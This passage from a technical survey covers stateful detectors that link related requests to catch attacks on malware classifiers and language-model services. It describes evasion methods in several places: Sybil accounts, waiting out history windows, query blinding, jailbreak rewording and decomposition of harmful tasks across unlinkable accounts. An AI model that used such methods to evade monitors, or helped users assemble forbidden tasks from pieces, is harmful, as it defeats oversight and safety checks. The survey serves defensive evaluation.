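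As with other sliding windows, a patient attacker can wait for each request to drop out of the history before sending the next. On a service with 200,000 submissions a day, each wait takes 72 minutes, so a 100-request attack takes five days. Rashid and Such consider this attack less practical because the attacker would need to know the size of the history. Indicators 3A and 4A would still work against such an attacker because they don't use the history.

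Rashid and Such also tested MalProtect against an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of its design. The attacker added fewer features at a time and removed some others, so that each submission looked more ordinary and less like the previous ones. The changes did not significantly raise the evasion rate, and sometimes lowered it, probably because the attacker removed harmless-looking features that were needed to fool the classifier. Against the three older detectors, the same attack succeeded 62% to 73% of the time.

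This is encouraging but limited evidence. The test covered only one classifier and only the Android collections, because the Windows data doesn't allow removals. The attack also chose its changes by a fixed rule of thumb, whereas an attacker with full knowledge could have used the autoencoder or the decision model to choose them.

### An earlier detector for industrial devices

*IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* (Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues), published in a journal in December 2022, describes a detector that analyses the history of requests to a malware classifier for industrial internet-connected devices. It is designed to stop an attack before it finishes. Rashid and Such do not cite this paper, and they incorrectly claim that MalProtect, published in 2023, is the first stateful defence against query-based attacks on malware classifiers. Their claim to have made the first comparison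 of several older stateful detectors on malware may well be right.

Esmaeili and colleagues call their method Stateful Query Analysis, a name that researchers from the same group also used for the text detector described earlier. Feng and colleagues call the malware version IIoT-SDA and describe it as a combination of Chen and colleagues' design and Blacklight. The detector arranges a program's byte codes in a matrix, like an image, and a neural network turns the matrix into an embedding. The detector then compares the embedding with its 11 nearest neighbours in the same account's history and refuses the request if they are too close.

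The encoder's training uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the data vary little. Suppose two independent numbers describe each program, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and two programs differ by 1 in each. The ordinary distance is √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.4. The Mahalanobis distance is √(0.1² + 10²) ≈ 10, nearly all of it from the second number, where a difference of 1 is ten standard deviations. Esmaeili and colleagues report that this choice improved the method, and that the method reached a detection rate of 93.1% over a wide range of adversarial examples. They used malware for ARM processors, which many small devices contain, so the figure isn't comparable with MalProtect's.

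Like Chen and colleagues' design, IIoT-SDA is vulnerable to Sybil accounts. Because it needs 11 neighbours, an attacker can split 100 requests across ten accounts without triggering an alarm.

The best attacks that Feng and colleagues adapted with OARS also beat IIoT-SDA almost every time. This shows that attackers can get around the similarity check, but it is weaker evidence that they can get working malware through. OARS builds on attacks designed for inputs such as pixel values, and a matrix that fools the classifier doesn't necessarily correspond to a program that runs.

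### Updates, families and other near-copies

Software naturally comes in near-copies. A company may release the same installer in 12 languages on one morning and a corrected version in the afternoon. Developers often build a program many times a day, and thousands of Android apps share the same libraries and templates. The benign submissions in the MalProtect tests came from a general test set, not from successive versions of the same programs, so the results provide little evidence of how MalProtect would handle these near-copies.

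The honest user who is hardest to distinguish from an attacker is a developer whose harmless program is classified as malicious. The developer removes a suspicious-looking library, submits the program again, and keeps making changes until the scanner accepts it. The log then shows a series of similar files from one account, with the verdict changing from malicious to harmless, just as it would in a successful attack. The service can't distinguish the two by the similarity of the files or a trend in their scores. It could check whether an established publisher has signed the file, but this helps small developers least and fails if a criminal steals the signing key.

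Criminals reuse code and produce many variants of one program, known as a family, which victims and security firms then submit for scanning. A detector may mistake these similar submissions for an attack even if nobody is trying to evade the classifier. The mistake does little harm with MalProtect, which responds by returning "malicious", because that is the right answer. The response may even catch a variant that the classifier would have missed. A service that responded by closing accounts could ban security firms.

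An attacker may also want false alarms. Kozák and Jureček modified harmless files so that classifiers labelled them malicious, and this worked about as well as making malware look harmless. If the submission history is shared, an attacker might get the next genuine version of a competitor's installer flagged by submitting altered copies of the current one.

### Scanners that the attacker owns

All of this assumes that attackers search for an evasive version by querying the vendor's service. But antivirus software usually runs on the customer's own computer, so an attacker can install a copy, test as many versions of their malware as they like without sending the vendor any requests, and release only the one that the scanner accepts. Researchers also test this way. Košťál and Jureček describe a research tool that can test modified malware against a commercial antivirus in a virtual machine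 (a computer simulated in software). For a scanner that works entirely offline, local testing is a larger gap than any weakness in MalProtect's indicators.

Many scanners do contact the vendor, however, through cloud lookups or telemetry. A cloud lookup queries the vendor's server about a file the scanner doesn't recognise, while telemetry reports detections and other events. The contents of these messages determine how much of an attack the vendor can reconstruct.

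| What the scanner sends | What the vendor can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | The whole search |
| A checksum of each unknown file | How many new files one computer produces | Whether the files resemble each other |
| Reports of detections | A run of detections on one computer | Versions that raised no detection |
| Features or a fingerprint | Similar files, across all computers | Changes that hide the similarity |
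| The file itself | Everything in the file, and its behaviour in a sandbox | Files tested without a connection |

Checksums alone are weak evidence of an attack. A computer that produces 100 files in an hour, none of them found on any other computer, is unusual, but a developer's computer does the same. If the scanner also reports detections, the vendor may see 99 new files flagged in a row and then one that passes. That looks much more like an attack, although a frustrated developer or a testing laboratory could leave the same record. If the scanner sent features or fingerprints, the vendor could run a detector such as MalProtect over the reports. Uploading whole files would reveal the most, but files can contain private data and some organisations don't allow uploads.

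Collecting files for retraining is risky because attackers can supply some of them. Košťál and Jureček added mislabelled modified malware to a classifier's training data. When these samples made up 0.5% of the data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

An attacker can avoid every kind of report by disconnecting the test computer, but then sees only the verdicts of the local part of the scanner. If the vendor keeps part of the classifier on its own server, the attacker has to send requests there to learn whether the program gets past that part too, and the vendor can log them. This setup adds a short delay for every unknown file and gives weaker protection to computers without a connection. The log may also contain only the end of the search, because an attacker who has already found a version that passes the local part starts from a much better candidate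 and may need only a few more requests.

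## Correlating requests to a language model

Antivirus software often runs on the customer's computer, but the largest commercial language models run on their developers' servers, so a developer can log every request. But the log is harder to interpret. Someone who wants forbidden help can reword one request until it gets through, which leaves a series of near-copies. They can also ask for the parts of the task separately, in which case the requests may have little in common.

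### Screening prompts and answers

A language model service usually has several layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse some requests. They also run separate classifiers that read the prompt, the answer or both, and stop the exchange if they classify it as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model's resistance to jailbreaks with the production classifiers switched off.

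A prompt classifier can finish before the model starts to write, so it adds little delay. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service that checks answers must either hold the text back until it has checked it, which delays the first words, or show the text as the model writes it. In the second case, the customer may already have read some of the answer before the service blocks it.

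Many of these classifiers read the whole conversation so far, which gives them some memory of earlier requests. But a customer can clear that memory by opening a new conversation, so the classifiers can't connect requests made in different conversations.

### Many versions of one request

An attacker who wants to get a particular text past a classifier makes small changes and tries again, much as an image attacker does. The log contains more evidence of the attack in this case, because someone who starts from a forbidden prompt gets a refusal at nearly every step, so nearly all the near-copies are already flagged.

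*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that was hard to stop in single interactions but caused many flags during its development. The researchers see this as a reason to monitor requests in batches. They used accounts that were exempt from bans, and say the repeated flags would probably have gotten a standard account banned.

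The simplest batch monitoring counts flags. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of honest prompts and a customer sends 200 prompts a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more false flags in a day is about two in a million, so an account with 50 flags stands out. But the errors are probably not independent, because someone like a toxicologist may send prompts all day that the classifier tends to misjudge. Similarity search can help distinguish the toxicologist from an attacker, because the toxicologist's flagged prompts presumably concern different substances and cases, while the attacker's are versions of one text. As with other short texts, the comparison needs a learned embedding.

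Some evidence suggests that this works across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups related requests from different users, and had six testers attack it for two months. The testers could see its scores and groupings, and sent more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. The researchers had designed the monitor for decomposition attacks and were surprised that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. The testers had reused variants of the same jailbreak across accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within the same conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

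### A harmful task in harmless pieces

In a decomposition attack, each request looks acceptable and the harm comes from combining the answers. Brown and colleagues give an example in their 2025 paper on covert misuse, which also introduced the buffer of 30 suspicious requests described earlier. People who applied for remote jobs under false identities used language models at each stage, for instance to draft cover letters and answer interview questions.

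Similarity search is bad at linking different kinds of requests that serve the same fraud. A fraudulent cover letter is more similar to thousands of honest cover letters than to the same applicant's interview answers, and a threshold loose enough to match the letter to the answers would put every job seeker in one group. A detector has to infer what purpose would explain the requests together. That inference is often uncertain, because honest applicants also ask for both cover letters and interview answers.

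Attackers also do this with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. In a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, an outside program split cyberattacks on about thirty targets into small tasks that looked defensive. According to the 2026 monitoring paper, Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

### Measuring uplift and detectability

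*Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, a test collection from a 2025 paper, measures how much a decomposition attack helps the attacker and how easily a defender can detect it. The attacker uses a weak model, which runs on their own computer and answers anything, and a company's strong model, which refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a task into innocent-looking questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. The defender can follow one user's requests across conversations and block that user.

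For a set of tasks T, the misuse uplift is

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. If the weak model already solves a task, the strong model adds nothing, so the questions had to be hard. They also had to be ones that a well-protected model refuses. An existing set of questions on dangerous knowledge, WMDP, failed that test, because two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of it.

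Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, and kept those that passed three filters:

- Several strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer. This left 4,042 of 4,800 candidates.
- Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, used as examples of safety-trained models, refused the question. This left 1,227.
- Weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50 questions on biology.

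An appendix gives the starting number as 7,500. The researchers also made 15 questions on cybersecurity. They used agreement between models in place of a verified answer, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. The last filter selects questions that weak models happened to fail, which lowers the weak model's baseline somewhat.

The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly, for strong models released in 2025. Each attack could send the strong model at most 12 requests per question.

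| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Improved decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition helped most against GPT-5, which refused nearly all the original questions and also resisted the jailbreaks best. The weak model got 28% to 33% right when it split the questions, answered the parts and combined the answers by itself, which is a little better than guessing among four options. Decomposition lowered accuracy on questions that the strong model was willing to answer, so the attack gains by avoiding refusals rather than by solving problems better.

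GPT-5 answered only 48% of the sub-questions, so a 12-question attack would leave about six refusals in the log. A defender could count these along with the classifier's flags.

The uplift also depends on the model the attacker already has. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, answered 73% of the questions both with and without GPT-5's help. As freely available models improve, a company's safeguards on questions like these matter less, unless its own models improve as well. The uplift was also smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them.

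### Detecting the prompt or the user

To measure detectability, the researchers split both the refused questions and ordinary WMDP questions into sub-questions. They then tested whether Llama Guard 3, an open model that labels prompts safe or unsafe, could tell which kind of question each sub-question came from. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.60 for decomposition attacks and 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks, which favoured the defender, raised these to 0.76 and 0.89, but decomposed questions were still harder to recognise.

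Judging a user's 30 most suspicious prompts together gave the better AUCs reported earlier, up to 0.86. The benefit is larger when an attacker hides a few harmful prompts among many innocent ones. The next table shows how many flags were correct at a threshold that caught 90% of harmful cases.

| Harmful share of prompts | Judging each prompt: correct flags | Judging the buffer: correct flags |
|---|---|---|
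| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

When one prompt in 100 is harmful, flagging every prompt would make 1% of the flags correct. The prompt-level detector is hardly better, at 1.5%. The buffer's flags were correct much more often, but more than four in five were still wrong, and in this design a flag blocks all of the user's later requests. The paper calls the share of wrong flags a false positive rate, so readers could easily mistake it for the share of honest users flagged.

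Brown and colleagues respond to the objection that Sybil accounts defeat a per-account buffer by arguing that new accounts take money and effort to create, and that switching between them may itself look unusual.

### Grouping requests across accounts

The 2026 monitor from an overlapping group of researchers drops the assumption of one account. For each request, it does the following:

1. An ordinary classifier scores the request, together with its conversation, from 0 to 1.
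2. The monitor computes an embedding and compares it with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious members and drops duplicates.
4. If the new request has a high score, or if several moderately suspicious requests from other sessions have gathered in the cluster, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse.

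This still relies on similarity, but the requests do not have to be near-copies. The pieces of one attack tend to share a subject because they serve the same goal. The clusters only collect candidates, and the language model in the last step infers their purpose. Comparing a request with cluster centres is also much faster than comparing it with every stored request, and about 99% of traffic had almost no added delay.

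To test the monitor, the researchers built a decomposition attack in which one model directed several others, each with its own conversation. They hid the attack's requests among ordinary traffic from coding and web agents, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request. With ten benign conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. A standard monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 75% of attacks while refusing something in 2.7% of benign conversations. With a hundred benign conversations for each harmful one, the first monitor caught 66% of attacks and the standard one caught 55%, and each refused something in about 1.5% of benign conversations.

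This is a real improvement, but the false refusals are a serious drawback. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, a 1.5% rate means refusals in about 400 benign conversations, which is more than the total number of harmful ones. Refusing one request also may not stop an attacker who can try again from another account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that the monitor does not solve the problem. Their testers found that changing the vocabulary could scatter one attack across neighbouring clusters, so the final version reads from several related clusters at once.

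### When the service can't tell who combines the answers

The ordinary traffic in that test was mostly routine software work, which makes an attack easier to pick out. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues tested a harder case, in which honest users ask for the same things as the attacker and the attacker can use accounts that the service can't link.

The researchers built 91 harmful programming tasks, to run only in a sandbox. Two commercial models refused every task outright, and a weaker local model failed to complete any of them alone. Each task needs several functions, and the full set needs 365. The service supplied every function when asked for it separately. The researchers then generated 11,393 honest requests for the same functions and ran the returned code to check that it did the same job. To be usable, a defence could refuse no more than 1% of these honest requests and no more than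 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

They compared several kinds of defence. Single-request scoring judges each request alone. Clustering follows the 2026 monitor described above. A running summary condenses the earlier requests and judges the new one against them. A ledger records which functions the service has already supplied, so that the service can refuse the one that would complete a task. The table gives the results when the attacker tried each request once. "False refusals" are refusals of honest requests for the same functions. The last two columns give results on 11 families of tasks that were not used to build the defences.

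| Defence | Attack success, main test | False refusals | Attack success, new families | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request, word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Single request, Granite Guardian | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Search for earlier requests with similar intent | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
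| Judge given earlier requests and task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Ledger with a language model as judge | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ledger using the nearest known function | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Privileged ledger for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every defence that stopped a substantial share of attacks refused far too many honest requests. The running summary was the best defence within the limits on the main test, but 97.6% of attacks still succeeded against it.

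The privileged ledger sets an upper bound on how well a defender could understand each request, because the researchers gave it the exact function that the request would provide. With one record for all accounts, it stopped every attack but also refused more than a fifth of the honest requests, because it added up functions that had gone to unconnected people. With a separate record for each account, it refused no honest requests but missed every attack from fresh accounts. A hypothetical defender who knew who would combine the answers could stop all the attacks without refusing any honest requests.

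Reading the requests more accurately would therefore help only to a limited extent. Five of the eight scores separated requests for the listed functions from unrelated traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. But the AUCs for separating attack requests from honest requests for the same function were close to 0.5 after the researchers removed a telltale template from the honest ones.

That template may also have hurt some of the defences. Four of the judges read only the first 400 characters, which for almost all the honest requests ended before the actual request began. The rows for clustering and the other judge-based methods may therefore understate how well a careful implementation would perform. The privileged ledger received the right function for every request, so it doesn't have this problem and its result is more convincing.

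In a separate set of tests under favourable conditions, the word-pattern classifier held attack success to about 9% and the nearest-function ledger to zero. But with one retry per refused request, attacks succeeded about 99% of the time against both.

### The limit and its assumptions

Sun and colleagues also prove how well an ideal defender could do. Suppose that a task needs four functions, for which honest users send 30, 50, 10 and 40 requests. Withholding any one function stops the task, and withholding the one with 10 honest requests affects the fewest. If the attacker's request looks just like those 10, the defender has to refuse all 11, including 10 of the 130 honest requests, or 7.7%. A defender who can accept only 5 false refusals on average can toss a coin to decide whether to refuse all 11 requests or none, and the attack then succeeds half the time.

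With many tasks, let D be the sum of these smallest numbers, and B the expected number of honest requests that the defender will refuse. The attacker's success rate on the least protected task is then at least

max(0, 1 − B/D).

For the 91 tasks, D is 1,998, so stopping every attack means refusing 1,998 of 11,393 honest requests, or 17.5%. If the defender can refuse only 1% of honest requests, or about 114, the attack success rate is still 94%. The defender can do better on average by starting with the tasks that require the fewest refusals, but disrupting a quarter of the tasks still means refusing 2.2% of honest requests.

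If everyone can try up to R times, the bound becomes

max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1)β))),

where β is the share of honest requests refused and d is D as a share of all honest requests. With β at 1% and d at 17.5%, the success rate is 94% for one attempt, 97% for two and 99% for five. The defender has to refuse all R attempts to withhold a function, and honest users who retry use up the budget in the same way.

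These results rest on several assumptions:

- The service has the requests, the account data and anything it can compute from them, but no independent evidence of who combines the answers.
- The attacker can open new accounts that look like those of honest newcomers, and pays nothing for retries.
- Nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request for a function from an honest one, even after retries.
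- The attacker needs the listed functions, and tasks don't share them. If they did, one refusal could stop several tasks, which would help the defender.

If honest requests for a function come from a few established accounts and the attacker uses a new one, the service can refuse requests from new accounts. In the most favourable arrangement tested, this stopped all single-attempt attacks with a false refusal rate of 0.8%. A company with long-standing business customers may be close to that case, but a free chatbot with thousands of new users a day is not. Even this defence weakens when the attacker can retry. With false refusals limited to 1%, the attacker's calculated success rate rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

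The most questionable assumption is that the requests look alike. The researchers enforced it by keeping all the requests fixed and rotating which one belonged to the attacker. A real attacker may be less careful, and the testers in the monitoring study left traces across accounts. The 91 tasks also qualified only because every function had at least ten honest requests, which a model had written. If a task includes one step that almost nobody else asks about, D is small and the defence imposes little burden. It is not known how many of the most dangerous tasks include such a step.

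### What developers say they do

Developers publish less about monitoring accounts than about testing models. In the September 2026 system card, OpenAI describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines safety signals from different conversations. The card mentions it in connection with tests on self-harm and violence, where the user's intent may not be clear from any single message. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, including requests on a wider range of topics with both harmless and harmful uses. A biologist flagged by mistake would keep their account but get less help.

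OpenAI made these statements about its own product and ran the tests with safety context itself. They don't establish how often safety context would connect the parts of a decomposition attack, or how many honest users the company flags. OpenAI also monitors all use of the model with tools for misaligned behaviour, but this checks what the model does and gives little evidence of whether a customer's requests add up to a harmful plan.

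In a 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. The model is inferring the request's purpose, but Anthropic measured this itself and only within single conversations. An attacker who opens a new conversation for each piece of a task would not trigger these concerns.

Given the limit result, restricting who gets access is closer to what is needed. Sun and colleagues list two kinds of measure that fall outside their proof. Reliable links between accounts and payment details can give the service independent evidence of who is asking, and restricted tools limit what an attacker can get from the answers. Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI said that its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities would go first to a group of testers. An attacker would have to get into that group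 before a new account was useful for such work. The company gave no figures on how well this keeps attackers out, and the restriction doesn't stop anyone from assembling tasks from the functions open to everyone.

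## Testing the detector against attackers who adapt

Most attacks in the tests described so far were designed for classifiers without a detector. An attacker who knows that a service compares requests can try to make related requests look unrelated. By adapting attacks, Feng and colleagues raised the success rate against four stateful detectors from near 0% to almost 100% in 2023. A detector's record against unmodified attacks is therefore a poor guide for a company choosing one.

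### A test protocol

An evaluator needs a copy of the service as it runs in production, a recording of honest traffic and several attacks. The test then has six steps:

1. Replay the honest traffic through the detector, decide what false alarm rate is acceptable, and set the threshold to match. Do not change it afterwards.
2. Keep the detector running, with its normal response, from the attacker's first request to the last. Count every request, including those that the attacker spends on studying the detector.
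3. Allow the attacker any number of accounts, and let them start again whenever the history is emptied.
4. Tell the attacker how the detector works, and withhold only what the service can easily replace, such as Blacklight's salt.
5. Use several attacks, distance measures and perturbation budgets, and test every kind of answer that the service returns.
6. Report attack success, the number of requests and detection coverage together.

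The false alarm rate comes first because all the later figures depend on the threshold. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight to ignore camera stills, it missed many more attacks. Ali, Azad and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, a 2026 evaluation from Birmingham City University, that AdvQDet's designers did not report a false alarm rate. Ali's team measured one on photographs of German traffic signs, counting an alarm as false if the matching picture showed a different kind of sign. AdvQDet flags two pictures if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold, and the table gives results for two thresholds.

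| Sign | False alarms at 0.90 | False alarms at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 | 100% | 33% |
| Speed limit 30 | 91% | 32% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 73% |
| Turn right ahead | 68% | 7% |
| Stop | 16% | 0.5% |

Because AdvQDet reuses stored answers, a false match between two speed limits can return "80" for a sign that reads 30.

If an evaluator pauses the detector while the attacker prepares, the attacker can gather information without the refused requests or closed accounts that would normally result. Feng and colleagues let every detector refuse requests or ban accounts at all stages of their attacks. Some detectors also need their memory filled before a test is fair. GWAD judges a series of 256 values, so Ali and colleagues filled its memory before the attack began.

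A test with one account makes any detector with per-account histories look better than it is. With a shared history, the test should include fresh attempts after each reset. Ali and colleagues therefore ran their attacks repeatedly with different random choices and counted a picture as lost once any run had succeeded. One attack on AdvQDet succeeded on 21% of the pictures in a single run and on 39% within ten runs. Independent runs would have reached

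1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 91%,

so some pictures are evidently much harder to attack than others. With daily resets, ten runs take ten days, whereas the pause-and-resume attackers against Blacklight needed three years or more.

Li and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who knows only that Blacklight is in use and one who also knows every setting except the salt. The MalProtect researchers also tested against the better-informed attacker, which is prudent because settings are hard to keep secret. According to Lee and colleagues, an attacker can estimate two of Blacklight's settings by trial and error.

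When an evaluator runs several adaptive attacks, the main result should be the highest success rate among them. Javeri and colleagues ran two and reported the higher rate. A stricter method counts a picture as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on 40 of 100 pictures and another succeeds on 30 different ones, the better attack has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who tries both has a success rate of 70%.

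A detector's results can depend as much on the distance measure as on the attack. In the tests by Ali and colleagues, the Square attack beat QPA, the graph-based detector, in only 1% of cases when an ℓ2 budget limited the change to the picture, but in 32.5% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. QPA's designers had tested it mostly with ℓ2 attacks. GWAD did far worse against the ordinary Square attack, which succeeded in 64% of cases at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, with only 8.7% of requests flagged, and in over 99% at 0.05, with only 0.7% flagged. A looser budget can't explain the result at 0.01, because nearly all of those adversarial examples also met the ℓ2 limit that GWAD's designers had used.

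A service that returns confidence scores needs a separate test. Chen and colleagues found that a version of the NES attack that uses these scores could succeed against their detector, which was designed for services that return only labels.

Coverage on its own can be very misleading. QPA flagged 98% of the requests in the Square test with the ℓ∞ budget, yet nearly a third of the attacks succeeded. The likely reason is that the successful attacks were short. Suppose that 32 of 100 attacks finish after 10 unflagged requests, while the other 68 fail after sending 700 requests each, all flagged. Coverage is then

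68 × 700 / (68 × 700 + 32 × 10) ≈ 99%,

although 32% of the attacks have succeeded. An evaluator can avoid the problem by also reporting coverage for the successful attacks alone.

Some attacks succeed for reasons unrelated to the detector. The ordinary Square attack beat AdvQDet on 4.5% of the pictures, and in all of these cases the classifier got the first request wrong, when the detector had no earlier request to compare it with. Sending each picture once, as a control, shows how many such cases to expect.

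### Disguising related requests

Chen and colleagues devised a strategy called query blinding to test whether an informed attacker could evade their detector. The attacker tries to learn the classifier's answer for a picture x without putting x into the history, by sending an altered version that should get the same answer. They alter each picture differently so that the versions don't resemble one another. The name comes from blind signatures, a cryptographic method for getting a message signed without showing it to the signer.

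Query blinding uses two functions. The blinding function turns x into one or more images that lie at least a set distance from it, and the revealing function estimates f(x) from the classifier's outputs for those images. In most of the 2019 tests, the attacker sent one altered image and used its label as the estimate of f(x).

Disguising the requests also degrades the information the attacker gets from them. Small alterations leave the requests similar enough to match, while large ones can change the label or hide the slight differences between neighbouring pictures that the search has to measure.

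The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. The last column gives the maximum number of alarms for each request count, since the detector can raise at most one alarm every 51 requests. Request counts are rounded, so the number of alarms can slightly exceed this maximum.

| Attack and disguise | Success | Mean requests | Mean alarms | Most alarms possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, random noise (Gaussian) | 0% | – | – | – |
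| NES, rotation | 7% | 10,200 | 198 | 200 |
| NES, brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 265 |
| NES, brightness, larger changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 480 |
| NES, disguise learned by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 263 |
| Boundary Attack, learned disguise | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 671 |

When attackers rotated images or changed their brightness, the detector still raised alarms practically as fast as its design allows. The learned disguise, the basis of the earlier cost estimates, worked better, and the NES attack that used it raised only a little over a third of the possible alarms. If the detector had used plain pixel distance instead of the trained encoder, it would have caught the same attack only 12 times.

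The 97 detections understate what the attacker has to pay, because the averages cover successful runs only. About one run in four failed, and a failed run could use up to 200,000 requests. If alarms came at the same rate in those runs, each would cost about 1,450 accounts, and an attacker who never gave up early would lose

97 + (0.24 / 0.76) × 1,450 ≈ 555

accounts for each finished adversarial example. Giving up after, say, 30,000 requests would bring the figure down a lot.

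Chen and colleagues also tried a mixed attack that used the service's answers to train a small substitute model around one picture. They gave the attacker information about the detector that a real attacker would have to discover. The attack succeeded in 14% of trials, with 82 detections, even though it only had to produce the most likely wrong label rather than a randomly chosen one. They concluded that substitute models might make attacks stealthier, but they found no attack that defeated the detector completely.

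A test like this puts only an upper limit on the resources an attack needs, because someone else may find a better attack, as had happened by 2023.

### Blacklight's stress tests

Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against simple disguises, including noise and small shifts, rotations and zooms. Blacklight detected every attack that succeeded. Some of these attacks succeeded in 90% or even 100% of runs, so the service was evidently still answering flagged requests. The results therefore don't show whether refusing those requests would have stopped the attacks. Feng and colleagues later confirmed that Blacklight kept success at 0% against query blinding.

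Next, they gave the attackers larger perturbation budgets. The table shows how many attacks Blacklight detected on CIFAR-10, first with the default threshold of 25 and then with 15. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

| Attack | Budget | Detected, threshold 25 | Detected, threshold 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.15 | 75% | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.20 | 40% | 95% |
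| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.15 | 55% | 70% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.20 | 40% | 40% |

Blacklight detected every run of ECO and of both versions of NES at every budget. The two attacks it sometimes missed move back towards the original picture, so with a larger budget they can stop earlier, probably before they have taken many of the small steps that produce matching fingerprints.

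Lowering the threshold restored most of the lost detection, but it did not improve detection of HopSkipJumpAttack at the largest budget. It also raised the false alarm rate from about zero to 0.74%, which would mean 74,000 false flags a day for a service with 10 million honest daily requests. That rate was measured on ordinary test pictures, without any video. Twenty runs are also so few that a detector missing one attack in seven would still catch all 20 nearly 5% of the time.

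Li and colleagues imitated future attacks that need fewer requests by keeping a few evenly spaced requests from each of their recorded attacks.

| Attack | 500 requests | 100 | 50 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NES, query-limited version | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 90% | 89% | 48% |
| NES, label-only version | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31% |

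Detection held up well down to 50 requests. At 10 requests, it fell to 31% and 48% for two of the five attacks. The thinned series only roughly approximate efficient attacks, because the attacker chose those requests as part of a much longer search. The researchers also simulated attackers who know the slope exactly at every step, as in a white-box attack. Blacklight detected every run of one such attack, which took about six requests on average, and 81% of the runs of another, which took about three.

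The most informed attacker that Li and colleagues tested knew every setting except the salt and changed each picture just enough to avoid a match. The accumulated changes exceeded the perturbation budget after 23 requests if no hashes were allowed to match, and after 533 if the attacker stayed just below the threshold. Li and colleagues regard this as proof that the attack is impractical, but that conclusion is too strong because trial requests can exceed the budget. Lee and colleagues later produced finished adversarial examples with small distortions that evaded Blacklight in its recommended configuration.

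### What input randomisation recovered

Researchers who published detectors after 2023 usually tested them against the attack by Feng and colleagues. In the Birmingham evaluation, a version of that attack based on Square never succeeded against AdvQDet, which flagged all but the first 3 of the attack's 700 requests. But Ali and colleagues also built a new attack that succeeded against AdvQDet. Detectors need to pass tests against existing attacks, but passing is weak evidence that they will stop new ones.

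A later test added input randomisation to AdvQDet. For each request, the service cuts out a random part of the picture and enlarges it to full size before processing it. The test used 200 ImageNet pictures and an attacker who could see confidence scores.

| Budget and number of runs | Attack success | With randomisation | Requests flagged | With randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 1 run | 21.0% | 11.0% | 41% | 56% |
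| 0.05, 10 runs | 39.0% | 21.5% | 55% | 69% |
| 0.07, 16 runs | 54.0% | 35.0% | 54% | 68% |
| 0.09, 22 runs | 75.5% | 49.0% | 53% | 68% |

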